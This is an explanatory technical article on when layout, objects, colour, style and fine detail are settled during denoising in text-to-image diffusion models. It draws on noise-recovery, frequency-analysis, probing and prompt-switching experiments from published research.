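# When concepts form during denoising in text-to-image diffusion models

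## How a diffusion model makes an image, and what a timestep measures

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are two well-known families of such models. The model starts from random noise and removes it over a few dozen steps. The picture's subject, arrangement, colours, style and fine texture appear during these steps, and researchers have tried to work out when each becomes settled. They want to understand the models, but the results are also useful to people who edit an image by changing the prompt partway through and need to know which changes will still take effect.

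### Adding noise and taking it away

Training starts from finished images. The trainer takes a clean image x_0 and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε, an array of independent random numbers from a bell curve. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed the two like this, and many later models kept the formula:

x_t = √(ᾱ_t) · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The timestep t indexes the amount of noise. Ho and colleagues used 1000 timesteps, so t = 0 is the clean image and t = 1000 is almost pure noise. The number ᾱ_t (read "alpha-bar") lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as t grows, so the image fades as the noise increases. The noise schedule sets the amount of noise at each timestep. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, each timestep replaces a small share β of the variance with fresh noise, β rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1 − β)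 up to t.

The denoiser is a network that takes the noisy image x_t and the timestep t and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t). Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimated and true noise for randomly chosen images, timesteps and noise. The same weights are usually used for all timesteps.

An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the image, because anyone who knows x_t and the noise can solve the formula for x_0:

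x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(ᾱ_t)

This is the predicted clean image. Researchers often examine it in timing experiments because x_t itself looks like static for much of the run, but it needs careful interpretation. Training on squared error pushes the denoiser towards the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t, and at high noise that average is a blur. A smooth patch where the fur should be means that many kinds of fur are still compatible with the noisy input. Dividing by √(ᾱ_t) also magnifies errors in the estimated noise. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, an error at t = 1000 becomes more than 150 times larger in the predicted clean image.

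To generate an image, the sampler (the procedure that calls the denoiser) starts from pure noise, uses the denoiser to estimate the noise, removes a small part of it, and repeats at a lower timestep. The sampler of Ho and colleagues also adds a little fresh noise after every step except the last. Other samplers add none. For example, *eDiff-I* (Balaji, Nah and colleagues, 2022) describes generation as solving an ordinary differential equation, so the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the image.

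### Latent space, prompts and guidance

According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all large image and video generators now denoise a compressed version of the image, called a latent, rather than its pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an encoder that compresses an image into a latent and a decoder that turns the latent back into an image. They then trained the diffusion model on latents alone. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, used an encoder that reduces a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels to an array of 32 × 32 × 4 numbers, about one forty-eighth of the original count. The decoder adds some of the finest texture after denoising has ended, so "detail" in experiments on timing mostly means detail coarse enough for the latent to hold.

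The prompt enters through cross-attention layers. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. A cross-attention layer then computes a query vector Q from every position in the image representation, and a key K and a value V from every text vector, and combines them:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the matches between queries and keys into weights that add up to one. The better a word's key matches the query at some position, the more that word's value contributes to the image there. The queries come from the noisy image, so a word's weight can change from step to step even if the prompt stays the same. Experimenters can also change the prompt from some step onwards, or give a different prompt to a single layer, and several of the main experiments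 on timing do one or the other.

Models rarely follow the prompt closely enough without extra help, which usually comes from classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blanked out the condition for a random share of the training examples, so that one network learned to estimate noise both with and without it. At each generation step they combined the two estimates:

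ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, c) − w · ε_θ(x_t, ∅)

The letter c stands for the prompt (in their own experiments, a class label), ∅ for the empty prompt and w for the strength of guidance. With w = 0 the formula returns the ordinary estimate. Larger values push each step further in whatever direction the prompt changes the estimate, which makes the images somewhat less varied. Peebles and Xie use a scale s = 1 + w, so "no guidance" means s = 1 rather than w = 0. Guidance probably affects timing too. If a new word is added to the prompt halfway through a run, guidance amplifies its effect, so a strongly guided model may still act on words that a weakly guided one would ignore. The time at which a concept forms, measured at one guidance setting, may therefore not hold at another.

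### The two common networks

The experiments use two designs of denoiser. One is the U-Net, a convolutional network whose first half shrinks the image representation to coarser and coarser grids and whose second half enlarges it again. Shortcuts carry information between layers of equal size in the two halves. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL use U-Nets, as did most leading models until about 2023, according to *oboro* (2025), a paper on training text-to-image models with limited data. Each layer of a U-Net works on a grid of a known size, so it is natural to ask whether the coarse layers carry layout and the fine layers carry texture.

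The diffusion transformer of Peebles and Xie cuts the latent into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token), and passes the sequence through a stack of identical blocks, 28 in their largest model. With patches of 2 × 2, a 32 × 32 latent gives 256 tokens. Every block keeps that number, so layers differ in depth but not in spatial scale. The network uses the timestep to rescale and shift the activations inside each block.

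Peebles and Xie conditioned their main models on class labels. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes two later designs that add text. PixArt-α inserts cross-attention layers, while MM-DiT lets image and text tokens attend to one another in a joint attention layer. Stable Diffusion 3, the subject of *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), uses MM-DiT, so an experiment that intervenes on cross-attention layers can't be repeated exactly on it.

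### Timestep, sampling step and noise level

The word "step" can refer to different quantities. A training timestep is the index t, which usually runs from 1000 down to 0. A sampling step is one round of denoising during generation. Samplers skip most timesteps, so there are far fewer sampling steps. With guidance, each round evaluates the network twice but still counts as one step. Peebles and Xie trained with 1000 timesteps and sampled with 250 steps. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) used 50 steps for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 40 for SDXL. After ten steps, Stable Diffusion 2.1 is at t = 800 and SDXL is at t = 750, so "step ten" refers to a different timestep in each model.

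The noise level is the physical quantity behind the two indices. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, the variance of the image signal divided by the variance of the added noise. For the mixing formula above, and for images scaled to a variance of about one, *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023) gives it as

SNR(t) = ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)

The timestep index can be a misleading guide to how much noise remains. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, half of the timesteps have passed by t = 500, but the SNR is still only about 0.085, which means that the noise has almost twelve times the variance of the image. Signal and noise become equal only near t = 260.

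Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use rectified flow, a way of training in which the noisy input is a straight-line mix of image and noise, (1 − σ) · x_0 + σ · ε. The weight σ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the clean image, and the ratio becomes

SNR = ((1 − σ) / σ)²

*Connective Viewpoints of Signal-to-Noise Diffusion Models* (2024) lists the same relation in logarithmic form. Halfway along, at σ = 0.5, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is exactly 1, compared with 0.085 at the halfway timestep of the older schedule. Hoogeboom, Heek and Salimans (2023) stress in *simple diffusion* that the SNR is what matters, a finding they take from *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021). Some models don't use a timestep index at all. The denoiser of Balaji and colleagues uses the standard deviation of the noise added to a full-strength image as its label instead. They also write this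 as σ, but it can be much larger than 1, unlike the σ of rectified flow.

Authors also number time in opposite directions, which makes results easy to misread. Ho and colleagues put the clean image at t = 0, while the index in Ho and Salimans's sampling procedure counts upwards from noise to image. Both conventions also appear in work on rectified flow. *Connective Viewpoints* puts the clean image at t = 0, while *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, puts noise at time 0 and the image at time 1. *MMFace-DiT* (2026), a paper on generating faces, uses both conventions on one page because it covers two versions of its model, trained by different methods. The subscript 0 marks the clean latent in one formula and the noise in the next. It is safer to use "early" for high noise, near the start of generation, and "late" for low noise, near its end, than to rely on the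 numbers.

### Three meanings of "when"

Localizing a concept in time means finding the range of noise levels in which denoising determines whether the finished image will contain it. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the starting noise and the prompt already determine every pixel, so in one sense everything is settled before the first step. The question therefore becomes useful only once a researcher specifies what to measure or change along the way, and there are at least three options.

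A researcher can stop the run at some timestep and try to detect the concept in the intermediate state, for instance by inspecting the predicted clean image or by training a small classifier on the network's activations. The concept is *readable* from the earliest point where detection succeeds. This point depends partly on the detector, since a better one might detect the concept sooner.

A researcher can also change the prompt partway through a run and check the final image. A concept is *insertable* at a timestep if adding it to the prompt at that point still makes it appear in the image. It is *fixed* if it still appears when the researcher removes it from the prompt at that point.

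Suppose someone runs all three tests on the prompt "a red cat, sitting", in a model that goes from t = 1000 to t = 0, and gets these dates. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Readable from | Insertable until | Fixed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| sitting | t = 900 | t = 800 | t = 750 |
| red | t = 700 | t = 450 | t = 850 |

In the intermediate states, the pose appears well before the colour. Deleting words from the prompt gives the opposite order, because the colour is fixed at t = 850 and the pose not until t = 750.

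In the row for "red", the insertion test can still add the colour between t = 850 and t = 450, but the deletion test can no longer remove it, because the two tests use different runs. In the deletion run, the first 150 timesteps have left a faint reddish tint, too weak for the detector to find. The denoiser builds on that tint, and nothing in the new prompt, "a cat, sitting", counteracts it. In the insertion run, the cat starts out grey, but the prompt includes "red" at every remaining step and guidance strengthens its effect. The coat can change colour long after the animal's outline has set. Replacing "red" with "grey" instead of dropping it would be a different test and would probably give a different timestep. Sammani and colleagues ran both insertion and deletion tests on real models and found that deletion tended to stop working considerably earlier.

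### The claim under test

The common summary is that layout and objects appear early in denoising, and style and detail appear late. Ho and colleagues gave an early version of this after watching the predicted clean image change during generation. They wrote, "Large scale image features appear first and details appear last." Their example came from a model trained without text prompts on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. The remark was about the size of the features visible in the prediction and didn't address style. Balaji and colleagues extended the idea to text-to-image models. They argue that the denoiser relies mostly on the prompt while its input is mostly noise, and that later it largely ignores the prompt and uses what is already visible to add fine detail.

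Large shapes should become recoverable before small ones, because averaging neighbouring pixels reduces noise. Hoogeboom and colleagues calculate that averaging an evenly coloured block of s × s pixels raises the SNR by a factor of s², since the colour stays the same while the independent noise in the pixels partly cancels out. At t = 500 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, a single pixel has an SNR of about 0.085, while the average over an 8 × 8 block has one of about 5.5. A thumbnail of the noisy image is therefore fairly clear when the individual pixels are still close to useless.

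By the same arithmetic, a blue cast or a dark, night-time palette should be recoverable about as early as the layout, because it covers the whole picture. Brush strokes and film grain are small, so they should come later. "Style" includes both, so the arithmetic doesn't support the idea that style comes late, and the summary's claim about style needs separate evidence.

That evidence comes from several kinds of experiment. Some add noise to real images and check what a model can recover. Others change the prompt during generation, train separate denoisers for different noise levels, or read and alter the network's internal features. Because the tests differ, two experiments can give different timesteps for when the same concept forms, and both can be right.

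## What can be recovered from an image at each noise level

One way to find out when large and small features form is to add a known amount of noise to a real image and see how much of the image a model can restore. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt at this in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, which later work on timing still cites. They wanted to improve training. A diffusion model trains on about a thousand noise levels, and it wasn't clear what the model learns at each level or which levels matter most for image quality.

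### Noising and restoring photographs

Choi and colleagues' first test doesn't need a diffusion model. They made two noisy copies of a photograph of a face, with the same amount of noise but different random draws, and one noisy copy of a different face. They then measured the distance between the two copies of the same face, and between copies of different faces, with LPIPS, which uses a trained neural network to measure how different two images look. They averaged the results over 200 random sets of three noisy copies.

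With little noise, noisy copies of the same face are much closer in LPIPS distance than copies of different faces. As the noise grows, the two distances converge until LPIPS can no longer be used to tell whether two noisy images came from the same photograph. Recognisable content disappears as the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 1 to 0.01.

The second test used a trained denoiser, which might find traces that LPIPS misses. The researchers added noise to an image up to some timestep, then had the model denoise it fully. The restored image can reliably match the original only in features that survived the noise, because the model has to invent the rest. The researchers used these comparisons to divide the noise levels into three stages. The last column of the table gives the stage bounds converted to the schedule of Ho and colleagues.

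| Stage | SNR | What the restored image shares with the original | Timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | below 0.01 | Coarse features, such as the overall colour scheme | 1000 to about 675 |
| Content | 0.01 to 1 | Recognisable content | about 675 to 260 |
| Clean-up | 1 to 10,000 | Nearly everything | about 260 to 0 |

These bounds are rough because Choi and colleagues compared the restored images by eye and placed the limits at round powers of ten. Their models worked directly on the pixels of 256 × 256 images and took no prompts. At the same SNR, noise removes more from a small image than from a large one, so the bounds don't carry over directly to other resolutions.

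Even so, the stages only partly fit the summary "layout early, style and detail late". The overall colour scheme, which most people would count as part of an image's style, appears in the earliest stage. Visible detail also appears before the end. On this account, the features that make a face recognisable return in the middle, and the last quarter of the timesteps adds only detail too faint to notice.

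### A training weight based on the stages

Choi and colleagues then used the stages to change how a model trains. The training objective is a sum of losses, one for each timestep t, and each loss has a weight λ_t. Ho and colleagues had in effect chosen weights that count the squared error in the estimated noise equally at every timestep. The new weights are

λ'_t = λ_t / (k + SNR(t))^γ

The exponent γ sets how strongly the formula reduces the weight of nearly clean images, and γ = 0 leaves the old weights unchanged. The constant k keeps the weight from becoming very large when the SNR is close to zero. The researchers used k = 1 and a γ of either 0.5 or 1. With both set to 1, an error at an SNR of 0.01 keeps 99% of its old weight, an error at an SNR of 1 keeps half, and an error at an SNR of 100 keeps about 1%. Training therefore concentrates on the coarse and content stages. The clean-up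 stage still needs some weight, because when γ was above 2 it received almost none and the generated images had noise artefacts.

The researchers compared image quality using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. With 1000 sampling steps, the new weights lowered FID from 7.86 to 6.92 on FFHQ, a set of about 70,000 face photographs, and from 9.60 to 6.95 on a set of bird photographs. On MetFaces, which has only about 1000 images, FID fell from 44.34 to 36.80 with 250 steps. Models with the old weights also tended to produce images with shifted colours. Choi and colleagues suspect that these models used too much capacity on imperceptible detail and so did not learn global colour properly.

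The gains suggest that ordinary training gives nearly clean images too much weight, but they are weak evidence for exactly where each stage begins and ends. FID relies on a network trained to recognise objects, so any model that gives up invisible detail for visible content probably scores better on it. The benefit also varied with the network's design, and in one variant FID improved only from 47.62 to 47.37.

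The researchers also tried spending more of a fixed budget of 250 sampling steps on the middle third of the timesteps, which lies inside the content stage on the schedule of Ho and colleagues. FID worsened from 10.88 to 12.23. Apparently, the noise levels that deserve more weight in training are not the ones where the sampler needs more steps, so it would be misleading to call the content stage "the important one" in general.

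### Why large features survive more noise

The averaging of neighbouring pixels already explains roughly why large shapes survive more noise. A more exact account uses spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that a pattern makes across the image. A Fourier transform rewrites any image as a sum of such patterns. Patterns with few cycles carry the layout and the broad areas of colour, while patterns with many cycles carry fur, grain and sharp edges. In photographs the power of these patterns falls steeply as the frequency f rises, roughly as 1/f². The noise is flat, meaning that it has the same power at every frequency. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, therefore give each frequency i its own signal-to-noise ratio:

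SNR_i(t) = ᾱ_t · C_i / (1 − ᾱ_t)

Here C_i is the variance of that frequency across clean images. The formula is the ordinary SNR multiplied by C_i, so a frequency with a hundred times the power has a hundred times the SNR at every timestep.

Suppose C = 2048 / f², which gives a 256 × 256 pixel image a variance of roughly one. A coarse pattern with 4 cycles across the image then has C = 128, and a fine pattern with 64 cycles has C = 0.5. The two noise levels below are the bounds of the content stage.

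| Overall SNR | SNR of the coarse pattern (4 cycles) | SNR of the fine pattern (64 cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.28 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 128 | 0.5 |

At an overall SNR of 0.01, the coarse pattern is slightly stronger than the noise, while the fine pattern is 200 times weaker than the noise. At an overall SNR of 1, the coarse pattern is almost free of noise, but the fine pattern is only half as strong as the noise. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the coarse pattern is as strong as the noise at about t = 690, and the fine pattern at about t = 195.

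A trained denoiser can probably recover fine patterns better than this calculation suggests, because the calculation treats each frequency separately, while the frequencies in a photograph are related. For example, the broad outline of a cat limits where its whiskers can be. This may be why the restored images of Choi and colleagues start to look the same as the originals at an SNR of about 1, when the finest patterns in the example are still below the noise.

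The order from coarse to fine depends on the kind of noise. Falck and colleagues also trained models with noise shaped so that every frequency has the same SNR at each timestep. These models generate coarse and fine patterns at the same pace. They performed about as well as ordinary models on standard image benchmarks and produced better high frequencies, so a diffusion model can make good images without settling the layout first. Ordinary models settle it first because their noise is equally strong at every frequency, and as it increases, it hides the weak high frequencies of photographs before the strong low ones.

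Most text-to-image models denoise latents rather than pixels, so the explanation also requires latents to have a similar spectrum. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation*, consider this assumption reasonable because an encoder must preserve an image's spatial structure for the decoder to rebuild it. When they regenerated an image from an edited prompt, they mixed frequency components of the original run's noisy latent into the new run and gradually relaxed the mixing. The new image kept the original composition and still took on the edit. This is what one would expect if the low frequencies of a latent carry the layout early in the run, but it doesn't show that latents follow the same power law as photographs.

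### Measurements during generation

Hwang, Park and Jo (2024), in *Resolution Chromatography of Diffusion Models*, calculated which scale of feature should be emerging at each timestep and then checked the result on a text-to-image model. They start from the same averaging effect, by which halving the resolution multiplies the SNR by four. The small image hidden inside a noisy large one is therefore as clear as a small image noised to some lower timestep τ, where SNR(τ) = 4 · SNR(t). After m halvings the factor is 4^m, and the matching timestep is τ_m. They define the share of the signal that emerges at resolution m as

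r_m(t) = (1 / Z) · dᾱ_(τ_m) / dt

where Z is the sum of the same derivative over all resolutions, so that the shares add up to one. The formula contains nothing about the images, only the noise schedule. It still agrees with the frequency account, because under a 1/f² spectrum a pattern with half the frequency has four times the power.

The researchers found that, on average over 500 samples, the predicted clean image changed mostly at low frequencies early in generation and more at high frequencies later. They then tested DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model that works directly on pixels, at a size of 64 × 64. At each timestep, they took the difference between the noise estimates with and without the prompt, which classifier-free guidance amplifies, and split it by resolution. Coarse resolutions made up most of the difference early in the run and fine ones made up most of it late, broadly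 as the formula predicts.

The second measurement is more relevant to concepts because it isolates the contribution of the prompt. Early in the run, the prompt mostly alters features that span large parts of the picture. However, Hwang and colleagues scaled the shares to add up to one at every timestep, so the shares don't show whether the prompt has more influence early or late. They call the check indirect and report differences in the details. They suspect that the signal in real images is spread unevenly over the frequencies and that the model hasn't perfectly learned to reverse the noising.

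*FeRA* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in November 2025 and presents a method for fine-tuning image models, reports that energy shifts steadily from low to high frequencies as denoising proceeds. The paper describes this as a measurement of the noisy intermediate images, but the high-frequency share of their energy should fall during generation. Flat noise has most of its energy at high frequencies because there are more of them. In the worked example above, patterns finer than 64 cycles hold about 80% of the energy of pure noise and about 15% of the energy of the finished image. A rise would make sense for the signal the model has recovered so far, such as the predicted clean image, and it's safer to read the result that way.

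Yin and colleagues also followed 100 generation runs and found that the high-frequency share at t = 500 varied between images, from about 0.25 to 0.60, with texture-rich images at one end and simple ones at the other. Line art also stood out, because edges dominate it even halfway through the timesteps. The layout of a line drawing consists largely of thin lines, so it can't be equated with low-frequency content, and an average curve for photographs may be a poor guide to such images.

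### Style is spread over many frequencies

Style, as Yin and colleagues measured it, mixes features from both ends of the frequency range, so the formulas above can't give a single time at which it forms. They used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to score how well a fine-tuned model had learned a style. The overall score gave a weight of 20% to the colour palette, 15% to lighting and mood, and 20% to local texture such as brush strokes. The remaining 45% went to general faithfulness to the style and its intensity.

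Style words in a prompt have similarly broad effects. Hwang and colleagues found that asking Stable Diffusion 1.5 for an oil painting of a skyline added paint texture but also changed coarse features, making the whole picture flatter and simpler. A timing result for "style" therefore needs to specify whether it refers to colours, lighting, brushwork or how much shapes are simplified.

### The best noise level for recognising what an image shows

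Researchers can also test what survives the noise by reading the denoiser's internal activations instead of its output. In *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (NeurIPS 2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues added noise to labelled images, passed them through a trained denoiser and recorded the activations of one layer. They then trained a linear classifier to predict each image's class from those activations alone, and repeated this at many noise levels.

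Accuracy peaked at an intermediate noise level, slightly above its value for the cleanest images, and fell sharply at high noise. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it was 93.7% at σ = 0.008, 95.2% at σ = 0.06 and 56.2% at σ = 1.92, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to a full-strength image. A large diffusion transformer, DiT-XL/2, showed the same pattern on a set of ImageNet photographs, with 73.5% at σ = 0.01, a peak of 76.1% at about σ = 0.2, and 7.8% at σ = 6.1.

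Li and colleagues explain the peak with a simplified model of image data. Each class varies along a few directions of its own. Images also vary more weakly, with relative size δ, in ways unrelated to the class, such as the background. The best possible denoiser multiplies the class directions by 1 / (1 + σ²) and the irrelevant ones by δ² / (δ² + σ²). With δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, it keeps 96% of the class signal but only 50% of the irrelevant variation, so the class becomes easier to identify. As σ grows further, the noise makes the class ambiguous, so the denoiser blends the directions of several classes and accuracy falls.

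Two further experiments support the idea that the peak comes from what the network does at each noise level. In one, the researchers fed in clean images but varied the noise level given to the network, and the peak remained. In the other, they trained on fewer and fewer images until the model memorised them. The peak faded, and accuracy only declined as the noise grew. The explanation has limits, because artificial data with well-separated classes produced no peak.

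"Intermediate" is slightly misleading here, because the peaks occur when the image is nearly clean. Using SNR = 1 / σ², they lie at SNRs of about 280 and 24, or roughly t = 15 and t = 60 out of 1000 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues. Both are deep inside the range that Choi and colleagues call clean-up. The two results don't conflict, because the denoiser's activations can still represent what the image shows very well when little visible remains to be determined. The class is also readable long before the peak. Even at σ = 1.92, where the SNR is about 0.27, accuracy is 56.2%, far above the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10.

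### Surviving noise and being decided

Most of these tests add noise to finished images and measure what survives at each noise level. Generation starts from noise, with no original to recover, but the two are linked because a well-trained model should pass through intermediate states that resemble noised photographs. If a photograph's overall colours can still be recovered at an SNR of 0.01, then a generated state at the same SNR should largely determine the overall colours of the final image. The mathematical theory of decision times makes this link precise.

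The link is weaker when the model uses a prompt. Choi and colleagues' models took no prompts, so the noisy image was the only source of information about the result. In a text-to-image model, a new prompt may still change a colour that is already easy to recover, like the cat's grey coat in the earlier example. A feature can also be settled before any recovery test could detect it, like the faint reddish tint in the same example.

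## Switching the prompt partway through generation

Most noise-recovery tests leave out the prompt. To find out when the prompt matters, researchers start a run with one prompt, replace it with another at a chosen step, and check which of the two the finished image matches.

### One pair of prompts, five images

In 2022, Balaji and colleagues at NVIDIA published a demonstration that later papers on timing still cite. They generated five images, switching from Prompt 1 to Prompt 2 at a different point in each, and labelled them 0%, 7%, 30%, 60% and 100%. They define the percentage as the share of steps completed before the switch, but their description of the images doesn't fit that definition.

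They find no visible difference between the 0% and 7% images and conclude that text has no effect in the last 7% of denoising. But by their definition, the 7% image used Prompt 1 for the *first* 7% of the steps and Prompt 2 for the rest, so the comparison would show that text has no effect at the start, the opposite of what they argue. Their account makes sense if the percentage is instead the share of steps, at the end of the run, that used Prompt 2, so the table uses that reading.

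| Label | Steps with Prompt 1 | Steps with Prompt 2 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | All | None | Starting point for the comparison |
| 7% | First 93% | Last 7% | No visible difference from the 0% image |
| 30% | First 70% | Last 30% | A mixture, with a lion and honey in place of a lemur and cards |
| 60% | First 40% | Last 60% | Prompt 2 overrides Prompt 1 |
| 100% | None | All | Prompt 2 alone |

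The 30% image fits poorly with the idea that objects are settled early. With 70% of the steps complete, a new prompt could still turn a lemur into a lion. The lion probably took over the lemur's position and rough outline, which would explain why the image shows the influence of both prompts. A switch from a lemur to a lighthouse might well have failed at the same point.

One pair of prompts can't settle how general this is. The percentages also count sampling steps rather than noise levels.

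### Attention to the words

Balaji and colleagues used maps of their network's attention to support training separate networks for different noise levels. Their network includes an extra null token that can take up the cross-attention weight when no word is useful. The words of the prompt receive strong attention at high noise, but most of the weight goes to the null token at low noise. Self-attention, through which positions in the image take in information from one another, is spread evenly over the image at high noise and follows the image's content at low noise.

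Attention weights are only a rough guide to how much the text influences the image. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than 90% of the cross-attention weight goes to the marker at the start of the prompt. The text encoder reads from left to right, so this marker contains no information about the words that follow. The words influence the image through the small remaining share, so a low weight doesn't prove that the text has stopped affecting the image.

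Balaji and colleagues also built a tool, "paint-with-words", that relies on the same pattern. The user paints a region of the canvas and assigns it a phrase from the prompt. The tool then raises the attention between that region and that phrase:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax((Q Kᵀ + w · A) / √d) · V

The matrix A marks which image positions belong to which words, and w sets the strength of the push:

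w = w′ · log(1 + σ) · max(Q Kᵀ)

Here w′ is a constant the user picks, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the last factor keeps the push in proportion to the ordinary attention scores. The logarithm is about 2.4 at σ = 10, 0.69 at σ = 1 and 0.095 at σ = 0.1, so relative to those scores, the push is about 25 times stronger at σ = 10 than at σ = 0.1. This schedule fits the view that the positions of objects can still change mainly at high noise, but Balaji and colleagues chose it because it made good pictures in practice, not to measure timing.

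### Removing the prompt in thousands of runs

Yi and colleagues point out that Balaji and colleagues had shown the fading influence of text in a single case. Yi and colleagues tested it on 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs. After a chosen step, they removed the prompt and its guidance, and the model finished the image using its estimate without a prompt. They scored how well each image matched its caption with CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with text. The scores below are for runs of 50 steps with DDIM, a common sampler that adds no fresh noise.

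| Steps that used the text | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PixArt-α |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| First 40 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| First 30 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| First 20 | 30.5 | 31.1 | 19.6 |
| First 10 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| None | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.6 |

The two Stable Diffusion models barely depend on the text after the first 20 steps. In version 1.5, the first 10 steps account for 80% of the improvement from the text. PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, depends on the text for much longer.

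Part of that difference comes from the sampler. Yi and colleagues repeated the test with DPM-Solver, a faster sampler that needs only 25 steps. When PixArt-α received the text for the first 40% of these steps, it scored 29.4, close to its full score of 30.7. With DDIM, the same network scored 19.6 when it received the text for the first 40% of steps, compared with a full score of 28.2. The 40% mark therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed stage in the formation of an image.

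Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*, ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 25 steps and used an empty prompt either before or after step 10. Removing the text from the later steps left an image of an astronaut on a horse looking the same, but removing it from the early steps made the image very different. On the MS-COCO validation set, leaving out the early text gave a worse FID than generating with the text but without guidance.

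Liu and colleagues also found that the output of the cross-attention layers stops changing within 5 to 10 steps, on average over 1,000 captions. This is weaker evidence, because a constant signal can still affect the image. By contrast, reusing self-attention results for several steps did little damage to the image in the early phase but more damage later.

Why does the text stop mattering? Yi and colleagues explain it by splitting the direction in which guidance moves the noisy image x_t into two parts:

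∇ log p(x_t | C) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(C | x_t)

The first term on the right moves x_t towards images in general, and the second moves it towards images that match the prompt C. The second term shrinks once the emerging picture matches the prompt, because little is left to correct. Measurements during generation show that the prompt's contribution does decrease.

This explanation implies that removing a prompt and replacing it test different things. Late in the run, the original prompt has little effect because the picture already matches it, but guidance from a new prompt that conflicts with the picture can still change it. The text can therefore seem unused in a removal test at a step where a new prompt would still turn a lemur into a lion. How much the picture can still change depends on the remaining noise.

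A third experiment by Yi and colleagues seems to conflict with the 60% image of Balaji and colleagues, in which the prompt used for the first 40% of the steps had no visible effect. In Stable Diffusion, the marker that closes the prompt takes in information from all the words before it. The researchers combined the words of one prompt, such as "a blue bird", with the closing marker of another, such as "a brown chair", and the images mostly showed the object from the marker's prompt. When they used the swapped marker for only the first few steps and then restored the original, the images matched the swapped marker's prompt nearly as well as when that marker was used throughout.

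The two groups used different models, and the spacing of the steps may explain much of the gap. A sampler that starts at extremely high noise can take many steps before it determines any visible part of the image.

### Adding a style to a neutral prompt

Prompt switching can also test whether a model can change one attribute without altering the rest of the picture. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 50 sampling steps. They used a sampler that adds no fresh noise, kept the starting noise fixed and changed only the text.

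Their main example starts from the prompt "a photo of person". Using "a photo of person with smile" at every step produced a smile but also a different person. Keeping the neutral prompt until t = 0.7T, where T is the highest timestep, and then switching added the smile without changing the person. Other edits needed an earlier switch. The last column of the table gives the SNR at the switch, calculated from Stable Diffusion's noise schedule.

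| Added description | Switch at | Neutral steps out of 50 | SNR at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.7T | 15 | 0.09 |
| Red brick | 0.8T | 10 | 0.04 |
| Renaissance style | 0.9T | 5 | 0.015 |

Wu and colleagues describe these as changes to the later steps, but the style prompt was active for 70% to 90% of the run. Renaissance style had to be introduced after only five neutral steps, when the noise had almost 70 times the variance of the image. Switching at 0.8T also worked for a sunset but was too late for two of the four edits in that comparison. These results support the first half of the common summary, since a handful of neutral steps was enough to preserve the content. They don't support the second half, since an artistic style needed an earlier start than a smile, which is a small local feature.

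The best switching point varied from edit to edit, so Wu and colleagues replaced the hard switch with a blend. At each step t, the model receives a mixture of the neutral text embedding c⁽⁰⁾ and the style embedding c⁽¹⁾:

c_t = λ_t · c⁽¹⁾ + (1 − λ_t) · c⁽⁰⁾

An optimiser adjusts the weights λ_t, about 50 numbers, and leaves the diffusion model unchanged. It minimises the sum of two losses. The first uses CLIP to compare the change in the image with the change in the text, and falls as the two changes align. The second penalises differences in content between the new image and the neutral one. For most experiments, the researchers learned the weights from five images and then applied them to new images.

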